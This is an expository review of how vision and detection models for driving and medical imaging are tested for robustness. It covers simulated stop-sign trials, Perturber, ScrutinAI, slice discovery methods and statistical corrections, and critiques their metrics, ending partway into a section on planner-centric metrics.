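Vassilev and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to simulate a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They varied cloud, rain, fog, and the height and direction of the sun, each at three levels, and combined these with four degrees of obstruction, from a clear view to a sign camouflaged by a fire engine behind it. This gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more obstacles, including trees, graffiti and adversarial patches.

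The test used five detectors trained on COCO photographs: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. The indicator is their mean confidence that a stop sign is present, with any confidence below 0.20 counted as zero. The mean must reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign and stay above that value from then on. The standard deviation across the five detectors is a rough measure of uncertainty.

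Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather conditions. In clear weather, a parked ambulance that partly hid the sign caused a failure on its own. Mean confidence was practically zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres and fell to 0.55 three metres later, a drop that might cause a car to stop braking. When Vassilev and colleagues changed the sign's colour, contrast and texture, confidence at the stopping distance was only about 0.40, even in full sunshine.

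The test is too lenient in the rain. All the simulations use the dry stopping distance of about 26 metres, but by the study's own formula a car on wet asphalt may need 51 metres. A system could recognise the sign at 30 metres and pass the test, yet still fail to stop before the sign.

The standard deviation can also mislead when read without the mean. If all five detectors miss the sign, their confidences are all zero and so is the standard deviation. Similarly, the detectors' confidences for the altered sign at 31.55 metres largely agreed but averaged only about 0.15. The mean also doesn't show how well any particular car would detect the sign. If four detectors have a confidence of 0.95 and the fifth has zero, the mean is 0.76, which passes, but a car with only the fifth detector would miss the sign.

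Vassilev and colleagues checked their simulation results with a camera on a real test vehicle. They describe these trials as limited and report that perception deteriorated as the simulations had predicted. This qualitative agreement supports the general finding that such conditions impair perception, but it does not confirm the distances from the simulator. The selected cases also cannot be used to estimate how often such failures would happen on the road.

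### Answers without looking at the road

Some developers want vision-language models to explain driving decisions in words. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such models with 20,498 questions about road scenes, such as whether a certain car is turning. The models were tested with clean images, with images corrupted in 15 ways, and with no image. The corruptions included rain, darkness, water on the lens and a failed camera.

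The models scored about as well without any image as with clean images, often giving plausible answers based on general knowledge or hints in the question. rPC would therefore make them seem almost perfectly robust. They showed some ability to recognize that an image was degraded, but mentioned it only when asked directly.

One reason for the high scores was the choice of questions. In DriveLM, the dataset Xie and colleagues drew on, the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own next move was "going straight". A model could therefore reach that score on these questions by always giving the same answer, without using the images, and training on such data encourages this. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers and removed questions that depend heavily on earlier frames. They also prioritised cases that GPT-4o could answer, which helps ensure that the image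 contains enough information but probably favours GPT-4o and similar models.

The other reason was the scoring of free-text answers. ROUGE and BLEU, two scores developed for summaries and translations, measure how many words or word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "The car ahead is turning left, so slow down." A model without access to the image might answer "The car ahead is turning right, so slow down." This matches eight of the nine reference words and would score 89% on the simplest version of ROUGE. The correct answer "Brake: it's about to make a left turn" shares only the word "left" and would score 11%. An answer can therefore get a high score from stock phrases about driving, even if it gets the one word that depends on the image wrong.

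When a GPT model marked the answers without specific marking criteria and information about the scene, it also gave good marks to invented answers that sounded sensible. Xie and colleagues recommend structured questions, marking criteria for each task and more context for the marker.

The score without an image is also a useful baseline for the other conditions. Suppose a model scores 60 with clean images, 58 in fog and 57 with no image. Its rPC in fog is 97%, but clean images add only three points to the score without an image, and fog removes two of those points.

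## Changing a scene by hand with Perturber

Xie and colleagues removed the whole image to test whether a model's answer depended on it. Changing one feature at a time can reveal which features matter. Perturber, a browser tool that Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021) presented in *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, lets people do this by hand. The user moves sliders to alter a three-dimensional scene containing a dog or a vehicle, and watches the answers of two image classifiers change at the same time. Machine-learning researchers told the developers that an ordinary perturbation experiment takes several hours to set up.

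### What the user can change

Perturber has more than 20 sliders and other controls, which the user can combine freely:

| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Geometry | Rotate, zoom or shift the view |
| Scene | Replace or blur the background, change the lighting, remove the object's texture |
| Shape | Morph a dog into a cat, or a fire engine into a racing car |
| Colour | Shift the hue, reduce saturation or contrast |
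| Frequency | Suppress fine detail or coarse structure |
| Spatial | Cut the picture into a grid and shuffle the tiles |
| Attack | Run projected gradient descent one step at a time |

Nearly all of these take effect at once. The first step of an attack takes about ten seconds even on a powerful home computer, but the user can then fade the result in and out with a slider.

A synthetic scene is useful because a user can change each factor separately. Suppose a model recognises a dog in a photograph taken on grass but not in another taken on a street. The light, the viewpoint and the dog's posture probably differ too, so nobody can tell which difference caused the error. Perturber draws each picture from separate settings, so a user can swap the grass for a street and leave every pixel of the dog unchanged. The user can then rotate the dog to see whether the two changes together harm recognition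 more than either does alone.

The separation also makes the pictures less realistic, because a real street would change the light on the dog. Sietzen and colleagues consider rendered scenes representative enough for exploration, citing earlier work in which networks responded similarly to rendered and real images. That is plausible for an ordinary dog on a lawn, but less so for a dog with no fur texture, because there is no real equivalent to compare it with.

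Besides the five most likely classes, Perturber displays activity inside the network. A network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons, each responding to some pattern, such as an edge in an early layer or a dog's head in a later one. For each selected neuron, the user sees an artificial picture of the pattern that activates it and a map of where in the scene it responds. The classifier is Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. Because ImageNet includes many dog breeds, this network has many neurons for snouts, ears and fur, which is why the developers chose a dog.

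The user can compare three versions of the network. One had only standard ImageNet training, another also had adversarial training, and the third also had training on stylised images. The developers started the extra training from the standard network's weights so that a given neuron would keep roughly the same role in all three.

### Texture and shape

The stylised images come from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018). *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* showed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects differently from people. The researchers combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's shape with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 classified that picture as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%.

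They repeated the test with 1,280 such pictures in 16 broad classes. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 31.2% for GoogLeNet, the network in Perturber.

One likely reason is that ImageNet doesn't require a model to recognise shapes. A network limited to patches of 9×9 pixels, too small to contain most outlines, still had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which changes the texture but mostly keeps the shape. On the repainted images, the small-patch network scored only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape in 81% of cases, up from 22%. It also withstood almost every distortion better than the standard network did,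 though blur was an exception.

Sietzen and colleagues then tried to reproduce the texture bias with their sliders. When they morphed the dog's shape into a cat's but kept the dog's texture, the standard model did not switch to a cat breed. It did switch when they morphed only the texture. When they removed the texture, leaving a smooth dog, the standard model answered "piggy bank". The model trained on stylised images still named a dog breed, and the adversarially trained one answered "Siberian husky".

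They also cut the picture into tiles and shuffled them. The standard model still named a dog breed when the tiles formed a 7×7 grid. One neuron normally responds to dog faces looking left, but its map showed that it was reacting to strong contrasts around the mouth, wherever that tile had landed. Shuffling more easily disrupted the model trained on stylised images.

A robustness score that included shuffling would therefore rank the standard model higher, because its answer changes less. But a picture cut into 49 shuffled pieces no longer shows the shape of a dog, so a model that still answers "dog" is probably relying on fur and snout. A stable answer is a good sign only if the change leaves the object recognisable.

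Stability can also mislead when the object is recognisable. In another test, Sietzen's group turned the dog into a silhouette and rotated it. The standard model's answers kept changing, especially when the dog faced the camera, while the model trained on stylised images consistently answered "white wolf". That answer is steadier and closer to the truth than most alternatives, but still wrong. "Piggy bank", on the other hand, is not an absurd name for a smooth, animal-shaped object.

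These trials show that Perturber can display the texture bias. They are weaker evidence that someone could have discovered the bias with the tool, because the people moving the sliders already knew what to look for.

### Five researchers try the tool

To find out whether the tool could also reveal something new, Sietzen and colleagues asked five machine-learning researchers to explore it. Four did so in video sessions of about an hour, and the fifth sent a written report. In the sessions, participants said aloud what they were about to do and what they expected to happen, and the developers helped when someone could not find a function.

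Three of the five participants were co-authors of the paper, and two of those three had helped to design Perturber. The other two participants were Roland Zimmermann and Robert Geirhos, who was first author of *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They were all unusually well informed about how such networks fail, so their success is weak evidence of what an engineer at a car supplier would find in an hour.

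The main surprise was how easily the adversarially trained model's answers changed. Three participants noticed this when zooming or rotating the object, and two found that the model was very sensitive to the background. It gave the racing car an 11% probability of being a "racer" in front of grass and 7% in front of plain green. Blurring the background made little difference to the standard model. One participant found that tilting the dog and placing it on a street was enough to confuse the adversarially trained model. Tests that make only one change at a time would miss this combination.

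Another participant expected the model trained on stylised images to handle blur noticeably worse than the standard model, as Geirhos and colleagues had found, but it did no worse in the chosen scene. This does not contradict the earlier result, which is an average over many images. A single scene can't show whether a weakness is general, so Sietzen and colleagues treated the participants' observations as hypotheses and tested two of them separately, on a different network.

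### Testing the background

For these tests, they used a standard ResNet-50 and one adversarially trained against changes limited in L2 distance. To test sensitivity to the background, they used photographs that Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) prepared for *Noise or Signal*. Xiao's team grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. One set of these images, the Background Challenge, uses backgrounds chosen to cause errors.

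The adversarially trained model classified 12.3% of these images correctly and the standard model 22.3%. Random guessing among nine classes would give 11.1%, so the adversarially trained model seems to have done hardly better than chance. This comparison holds only if each object is scored on one background at a time. If a model had to classify an object correctly on several backgrounds for it to count, guessing would score far less than 11.1%.

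Both figures describe a worst case. Xiao and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 was right 76.3% of the time with random backgrounds. When they searched for harmful backgrounds, for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the model name the background's class. Some pictures of insect surroundings made the model label up to 52% of other objects as insects.

Lower accuracy on clean images might also explain the ten-point difference between Sietzen's two models more simply than an effect of adversarial training on backgrounds. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and less accurate models tend to depend more on the background. Xiao and colleagues measured this dependence as the drop in accuracy when an image was given a random background from a random class instead of one from its own class. The drop was 6.0 points for ResNet-50, which classified 77.6% of ordinary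 ImageNet images correctly, and 13.6 points for a smaller network that classified 67.9% correctly.

A larger test makes it more likely that adversarial training itself contributes to the background gap. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, examined 20 adversarially trained models, ten trained against attacks limited in L2 distance and ten against attacks limited in L∞ distance. The gap was larger than in standard models for nine of the L2 models but only five of the L∞ models. In the most affected ResNet-50, mismatched backgrounds removed 18.9% of the accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard version. In a separate test with land and water birds pasted onto the wrong surroundings, the gap grew for all ten L2 models and six of the L∞ models.

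They explain the difference with a simple linear model, which multiplies each feature *x* of an image by a weight *θ* and adds up the results to predict *y*. For the worst change *δ* within the limit *ε*, its squared error is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\langle x+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-\langle x,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The attack adds *ε*‖*θ*‖_q to the error. For an L2 attack, ‖*θ*‖_q is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for an L∞ attack it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

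Suppose the training images have one feature for the object and one for the background, and the two always agree. A model can give the object a weight of 1 and ignore the background, or give each a weight of 0.5. Both models make the same predictions on clean training images. With *ε* = 0.4, an L2 attack adds 0.4 to the error of the model that uses only the object and 0.28 to the error of the model that uses both, because the attacker has to divide the permitted change between two features. Adversarial training with L2 attacks therefore favours the model that uses both. An L∞ attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so the attack adds 0.4 in both cases and training favours neither model.

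If the background later signals the opposite class, the two contributions in the model that uses it cancel out and that model can no longer separate the classes, while the other model is unaffected. Moayeri and colleagues also show that L∞ training makes a model rely more on the background when the background signal is stronger than the object's. If the background signal in the example is three times as strong, a weight of 0.17 has the same effect as 0.5 did before, and the attack adds only 0.27.

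Real networks are not linear, but L2 training had the stronger effect in the experiments, as this argument predicts. Lower accuracy alone would not obviously produce this difference, although the two kinds of training may also reduce accuracy by different amounts.

The same study divided accuracy on altered images by accuracy on ordinary ones to adjust for lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet-C, where corruption affects object and background alike, the ratio was about the same for all models. On ObjectNet, with its varied scenes, it was lower for the adversarially trained models. This adjustment is imperfect because the ratio can itself fall with clean accuracy. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, it falls from 0.86 for a model at 80% to 0.77 for one at 60%, with no adversarial training involved. If ObjectNet behaves similarly, lower clean accuracy explains part of the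 adversarially trained models' lower ratio.

### Testing rotation

For the second hypothesis, Sietzen and colleagues rendered Perturber's dog, cat, fire engine and racing car from seven horizontal angles between −70° and 70°, at two camera heights and two distances. This gave 28 pictures of each object. For each object, height and distance, they took the view at −23.3° as the reference and calculated a fluctuation score:

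$$f_p=\sum_{y}\frac{\big\|\mathbf{l}^{*}_{10}-\mathbf{l}^{\,y}_{10}\big\|_2}{s(\mathbf{l}^{*}_{n})}$$

Here **l***₁₀ contains the raw scores of the ten highest-ranked classes in the reference view, and **l**ʸ₁₀ contains the scores of the same ten classes at angle *y*. The denominator is the standard deviation of the scores of all *n* classes in the reference view, which makes networks with different score scales comparable.

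Suppose there are two classes instead of ten, and the scores are 10 and 8 in the reference view and 7 and 4 after a rotation. The distance between the two pairs of scores is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the standard deviation is 2, this angle adds 2.5 to the fluctuation score. A model whose scores did not change at any angle would have a fluctuation score of 0.

The adversarially trained model had a considerably higher score than the standard model for three of the four objects. This agrees with what the participants saw, but it is limited evidence of a general weakness. If each object were equally likely to favour either model, the adversarially trained model would do worse on at least three of the four 31% of the time. The test also reused the tool's objects, so it shows that the observation holds for another network but not whether it holds for other objects. Each comparison kept the distance fixed,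 so it did not test the reported sensitivity to zoom.

The fluctuation score does not measure accuracy either. A model that called the dog a piggy bank with the same confidence from every side would have a perfect score. If the standard deviation were 2 and a rotation lowered all ten scores by 2, the fluctuation score would rise by 3.2, even though the order of the ten scores would stay the same. Counting how often the model names the right class at each angle would be easier to interpret, at least for objects whose class is clear.

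### Searching by hand or by program

Both tests used a fixed set of images to check a hypothesis formed by using the sliders. This check is sensible because a person who tries many settings and remembers the striking ones will find some failures in any model. However, the tests covered only selected observations, so it is unknown what share of the participants' impressions would be confirmed.

We also don't know how many weaknesses the participants missed. Even with only five positions each, 20 sliders give about 95 trillion combinations, and a person can look at a few hundred in an hour. Sietzen and colleagues suggest that the tool could guide users towards harmful settings, but note that the computation might slow it down. They did not compare their participants with an automated search. A fair comparison would give a person and a program the same scene and amount of time, then test the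 weaknesses each found on new images and count how many hold up.

Later work has automated parts of this process. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that examines a classifier by generating images, editing existing ones according to written instructions, and reading the classifier's confidence. The agent can change one aspect of a real photograph, such as its setting, without a three-dimensional model. This may separate factors less cleanly, because an image-editing model asked to change the background behind a dog might alter the dog too.

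Other programs search at the pixel level. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) starts with misclassified images of handwritten digits and flowers and looks for a small set of pixel changes that makes the classifier label them correctly. The search requires no guess about the cause, but someone still has to work out what the changed pixels have in common. With a slider labelled "background", the user already knows what has changed.

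Perturber's classifier was already several years old in 2021 and may behave differently from current models. Updating the whole tool would be laborious, because the roughly 300,000 pictures of what excites each neuron took about a month to compute on a machine with two graphics cards. But the participants relied mainly on the predictions, so a simpler version without the neuron displays might be nearly as useful. It would also work with a commercial model whose developer reveals only its predictions.

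Participants particularly liked the live display for images without a clear right answer, such as an animal halfway between a dog and a cat. A program cannot score a model's answer to such an image without data on what people see in it. One user's opinion is poor evidence of what people in general see, and Geirhos and colleagues used 97 observers to establish how people classify their altered images.

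## Finding a pedestrian detector's weak spots with ScrutinAI

Perturber lets a user alter one scene at a time. A developer who has already run a detector on thousands of test images instead needs to find out what the missed pedestrians have in common. *ScrutinAI* (Haedecke, Mock and Akila, 2022) presents a browser tool for this. It came out of KI Absicherung, a research project on safeguarding AI-based perception in automated driving, funded by Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy.

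The project developed its own collection of synthetic street scenes, with metadata in a table that describes each scene and pedestrian in terms people understand. The table might give the weather, the angle of the sun and the camera for a scene, and it gives details such as age, gender, clothing colour and the number of visible pixels for a pedestrian. A program that draws a scene can supply much of this automatically, whereas someone would have to add it to real photographs by hand.

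### How the tool works

ScrutinAI shows the same results in several views. The user can type a query to select rows of the metadata table, draw a histogram of one attribute, or plot two attributes against each other. Another view shows the images with the detector's boxes drawn on them. The views are linked, so a user who draws a frame around some points in a scatter plot sees the images of just those pedestrians.

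The developer computes the detector's predictions beforehand and loads them into ScrutinAI as a table. ScrutinAI therefore works with any detector whose results fit in a table, but unlike Perturber, it can't show how the detector would respond to a changed scene.

Haedecke and colleagues describe the analysis as a cycle. The analyst looks over the data, notices a pattern and forms a hypothesis, for instance that the detector misses people who wear a certain type of hat. The analyst then uses a query to select the matching slice and inspects its images to confirm, reject or refine the hypothesis. The results go to the people who develop the model, the data and the metrics, and the analyst can ask them for more metadata before starting again.

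The journal version of *ScrutinAI* (Haedecke, Mock and Akila, 2023) adds a search for images that resemble a chosen example, which is useful when the images share a feature that has no column in the table. It also names auditors as possible users.

### Forty missed pedestrians

The 2022 paper demonstrates the cycle on an intermediate version of a modified SSD, a network that locates and classifies objects in a single pass. The project had assigned each pedestrian a safety category, with category 1 for those it would be most dangerous to miss.

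The analyst searched for unoccluded category 1 pedestrians the detector had missed and found 40. They should have been easy to see, so the analyst plotted their horizontal positions to look for another explanation. All but four were at the edges of the image. The images showed that the frame cut off most of those at the edges, leaving them barely visible. They apparently still counted as unoccluded because no object stood in front of them.

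A second plot compared horizontal position with the number of visible pixels. Some of the missed pedestrians were large, and one stood in the middle of the image. Yet the same detector had found pedestrians sitting in a tree or hiding behind one.

The analysis found faults in both the model, which missed some large pedestrians, and the indicator, which counted misses of almost invisible people as critical. Haedecke and colleagues say that both findings led to improvements in the project's next release, but give no figures.

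The fault in the indicator could mislead a developer comparing two versions of the detector. Suppose a new version finds the four pedestrians away from the edges but misses five more people with only a shoe visible. The number of critical misses rises from 40 to 41, although the new version is probably safer.

Setting a minimum number of visible pixels would be better than ignoring everyone at the edge, because a person there may be about to step in front of the car. The minimum should apply to detected pedestrians as well as missed ones. For example, suppose category 1 contains 400 unoccluded pedestrians, 60 of them barely visible, and the detector misses 34 of those 60 and 6 of the other 340. Its miss rate is 10% overall but only 1.8% for clearly visible pedestrians.

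The real miss rate is unknown because the paper does not give the number of category 1 pedestrians that the detector found. This also weakens the finding about large pedestrians. If the test images contained 2,000 large pedestrians and the detector missed three, they might be the easiest group for it to detect. The analyst could check this by removing the condition "missed" from the query and comparing the miss rate for large pedestrians with the rate for everyone else.

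### When the experts disagree

The edge cases came from a doubtful labelling rule, but labels can also be unreliable because experts disagree about what an image shows. Görge, Haedecke and Mock (2023) examined this problem in *Using ScrutinAI for visual inspection of DNN performance*, using a network that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans.

The study used 490 scans, which three senior radiologists had labelled independently. A fourth set of labels combined the opinions of three other specialists, and the study treats it as a fourth radiologist. The same network, tested on the same scans, was 88% accurate when the third radiologist's labels counted as correct and 92.4% accurate when the fourth's did.

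Görge and colleagues then grouped the scans by how many of the four radiologists had reported a haemorrhage:

| Radiologists reporting a haemorrhage | Scans | Detected by the network | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 161 | 155 | 96% |
| Three | 37 | 25 | 68% |
| Two | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| One | 25 | 3 | 12% |

The shares here are calculated from the paper's counts. For the last two groups, the paper prints 61% and 44%, which do not match those counts.

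If every haemorrhage that at least one radiologist reported were real, the network would have missed 57. Only six of these misses are undisputed, and they are the network's clearest errors. The other 51 may or may not be labelling mistakes, because Görge and colleagues could not tell whether a lone radiologist had spotted a faint haemorrhage or mistaken an artefact for one. A scan that is hard for people to read is probably hard for the network too.

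The network did especially badly on epidural haemorrhages, which lie between the skull and the outer membrane of the brain. It recognised this type in only one of the 13 scans labelled with it. In 11 of the 13, it reported a subdural haemorrhage, which lies just beneath that membrane. Görge and colleagues conclude that the network had not learned to distinguish the two types, possibly because the training data contained few epidural cases.

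The count of 11 scans overstates the confusion, however. Six of the scans labelled as epidural also had a subdural label, so in those the network may have correctly found a second haemorrhage. The other seven had no subdural label, and the network contradicted the labels in at least five of them. But in four of the seven, at least one radiologist had also reported a subdural haemorrhage, so even some of these five may not be clear errors.

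*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tests methods for finding weak slices on dcbench, a benchmark with 886 settings, some of which were built to include slices with incorrect labels. Finding such a slice is useful, but the developer should correct the labels before trying to repair the model.

### Learning the descriptions from images

Two earlier tools for driving don't need a table of human descriptions. Gou, Zou and colleagues (2020) developed one of them, *VATLD*, at Bosch for traffic-light detectors. A network compresses each picture of a traffic light into 32 numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. Training encourages each number to represent a separate property, such as colour or brightness.

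The user has to work out what each number means by looking at pictures sorted by its value, which can be difficult. Pictures with very low values of the seventh number showed bright red lights, while those with values near the middle showed lights of ambiguous colour. Gou and colleagues acknowledge that linking the numbers to meanings requires elaborate displays.

Experts using this tool found that the detector had low confidence on very bright red lights, which were rare in the training data, and on some yellow ones. They also found missing labels by selecting boxes where the detector had very high confidence but the data had no labeled traffic light. The score had counted these correct detections as errors.

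The experts then generated 940 additional pictures of bright red and yellow lights and trained the detector further. Its average precision rose from 0.478 to 0.493 over all lights and from 0.599 to 0.643 for red ones, while it fell slightly for green ones, from 0.752 to 0.748. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the experts measured them on the same test images in which they had found the weaknesses. They also did not compare the detector with one that received the same amount of extra training without the new pictures.

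Gou and colleagues also tried adversarial training, changing the 32 numbers instead of the pixels. Average precision reached 0.504, or 0.518 when the experts' observations guided part of the process. The guided version also had 1,242 more training pictures, so the experts' observations may account for only part of the difference.

VASS, which He, Zou and colleagues (2021) presented in *Where Can We Help?*, does something similar for semantic segmentation. It learns to describe an object's position, size and proportions relative to the surrounding scene. VATLD considers only the traffic light itself, so it would not reveal that the detector fails in front of a certain kind of building. He and colleagues tried VASS on pedestrians and on lost cargo in the road.

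Haedecke and colleagues prefer human descriptions because they are easier to understand and, in their view, more robust than learned ones. Learned descriptions, however, may capture a property that nobody thought to record. An analyst could use both, searching with the learned descriptions first and then adding a column to the metadata table for any property that seems to matter.

### How often the hypotheses are right

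All these tools require a person to describe what a group of failures has in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often such descriptions are correct. It studied slice discovery algorithms, which find groups of similar-looking images that contain many errors, without using metadata.

Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 everyday photographs. Each group contained one kind of object, such as trains or broccoli, and showed which objects the model had missed. The students wrote down where they thought the model did worse. Each group came from one of two algorithms, Domino or PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the model's errors.

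To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues searched the test images for up to 40 that matched it. They called it correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object. They could check 136 of the 180 hypotheses:

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images that matched the student's description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
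| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. The 20-point requirement is strict, and a hypothesis that fails it may still describe a smaller weakness. But Domino also did best and random errors worst at every other threshold Johnson and colleagues tried.

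Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the images showed a clear pattern. When at least 15 of an algorithm's 20 images matched the description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the two algorithms. The three students who saw the same group all gave the same explanation for only 25% of the groups.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms mislead users by picking out failures within a group that the model handles well overall. Suppose a model finds 80% of trains, with or without snow, and the test set contains 100 images of trains in snow. An algorithm could select the 20 images where the model missed the train. A user would naturally blame the snow, although the model does no worse in snow than without it.

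ScrutinAI can avoid this problem because a query can return every train in snow, including those the model found. But the pedestrian case began with only misses, which can lead to the same mistake. Johnson and colleagues recommend that tools also show examples that contradict the user's hypothesis. Some later evaluations still don't check correctness. In *HiBug2* (2025), for example, participants chose which of two methods they preferred on qualities such as how coherent the slices were and how useful they were for debugging.

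*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a stricter test. Three experienced researchers examined the errors of four object detectors on more than 12,000 images and defined 21 kinds of failure, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Annotators then marked the objects that belonged to each kind. This work and a parallel segmentation task took them 1,500 hours in total.

Zhang and colleagues' method uses a language model to write hypotheses as full descriptions and a vision-language model to find matching objects. It produced 102 hypotheses, 74% of which corresponded to a failure the experts had defined, and it covered 90% of the experts' list. HiBug2, which combines simple tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded", produced 3,666 slices, 36% of which were relevant, and it covered 71% of the list.

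These figures probably overstate how well both methods work. Zhang and colleagues replaced all errors outside the experts' categories with correct answers, so the methods did not have to deal with the scattered errors of a real detector. The AI model that judged whether a hypothesis matched had also written the hypotheses for Zhang and colleagues' method. The comparison still gives some reason to prefer a few specific hypotheses to thousands of combinations of tags.

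### Small slices

The more conditions a query contains, the fewer examples it returns. Johnson and colleagues had to set aside 44 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each. Zhang and colleagues had too few examples of cars hidden behind trees to confirm that detectors miss them.

A confidence interval shows how much a small slice can tell. For a proportion *p̂* observed in *n* cases, the Wilson interval runs between

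$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The network in the medical study recognised 1 of 13 epidural haemorrhages, so *p̂* is 0.077 and *n* is 13. The formula gives (0.225 ± 0.207)/1.296, or about 1% to 33%. The simpler textbook formula, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), would give a lower limit of −7%, which is impossible.

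If the labels are correct, thirteen scans are therefore enough to show that the network recognises this type poorly, but too few to estimate how poorly. With 100 successes in 1,300 scans, the interval would shrink to between 6% and 9%.

Less extreme results in small slices are often inconclusive. Suppose a detector misses 10% of all pedestrians and 3 of the 13 who carry umbrellas. The miss rate for umbrella carriers is more than twice as high, but its interval runs from 8% to 50%, which includes the overall rate. A slice with no misses can also be misleading. If the detector finds all 30 wheelchair users in a test, its true miss rate for them could still be nearly 10%, because a detector with that rate would find all 30 in about one test in 20.

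The formula assumes the cases are independent. In synthetic scenes, the same digital figure may appear many times, and 13 pictures of one figure provide less evidence about pedestrians in general than pictures of 13 different ones.

### Searching through many slices

An analyst who looks at enough slices will find some with high miss rates by chance. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians regardless of their properties, and each slice contains 20 people. The chance that it misses at least five people in a slice, a miss rate of 25% or more, is 4.3%. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices; in a set that size, about 158 would have such a miss rate by chance alone.

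The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. It guards against even one false finding, but it also hides many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among all those reported. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

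where *q* is the acceptable share of false findings. The analyst then reports the first *k* slices.

Suppose five slices have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, four are below 0.05. With *q* = 0.05, the Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the analyst reports three. The Bonferroni limit is 0.01 for every slice, which leaves only one. Zhang and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a variant of their method and found that its results remained stable.

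Both corrections require the number of tests, which is hard to know when someone explores data interactively. Each plot the analyst glances at and dismisses is a kind of test. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which deals with failures of language models, mentions that an earlier tool, SliceFinder, uses alpha-investing during its search. This method starts with a budget of permitted error. Each test uses up some of the budget and each discovery adds to it, so the analyst doesn't have to fix the number of tests in advance. Haedecke and colleagues planned to have ScrutinAI track the user's steps for a final report, and that record would also show how many slices the user had examined.

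For most analysts, it is more practical to separate the search from the check, which *Measurement Under Selection* also requires. The analyst can explore one half of the test images freely, choose three hypotheses and test only those on the other half. The correction then has to cover only three tests, however many plots the analyst made before. All images of the same scene should go into the same half, because otherwise the check would partly repeat the search. With synthetic data, the developer could also render new scenes for each hypothesis, such as 200 large pedestrians in the middle of the image, which would solve the problem of small slices as well.

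### Missing metadata

A query can use only the columns in the table. If no column records umbrellas, their effect may appear under "rain" or not at all. *CB-SLICE* (2026) finds slices using a model that first predicts named concepts. It leaves to future work the cases where the list of concepts is incomplete, noisy or unavailable.

Other recent tools let users search without a prepared table. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for object detectors, combines visual exploration with plain-language queries. Zhang and colleagues use a vision-language model to score how well each object fits a written description. The model sometimes reports matches that aren't there, so they ignore low scores and check whether errors become more frequent as the match improves. This removes some false matches, but someone should still look at a sample of the images before relying on the result.

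No tool can make up for conditions that are missing from the images. Zhang and colleagues point out that statistical analysis may miss a weakness when the test data contain too few examples of it. If the street scenes include no wheelchair users, the developer has to render or photograph some before measuring how well the detector finds them.

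## Whether detection scores predict how a machine drives or acts

Suppose a test set contains 100 cars and 100 pedestrians, and a detector finds all but one of them without any false boxes. The miss lowers average precision for that object's class from 100 to 99, and mAP over the two classes to 99.5. The drop is the same whether the detector misses a car parked behind the vehicle or a pedestrian crossing just ahead, although missing the pedestrian is far more likely to kill someone.

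In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) propose weighting each error by its effect on the planner, the software that decides where the car will go. They run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much the two plans differ.

### Comparing two plans

The planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. It divides an area of 77 by 77 metres around the car into cells 30 centimetres wide. It uses a map and the objects from the last two seconds to estimate how likely the car is to be in each cell, in quarter-second steps over about the next four seconds.

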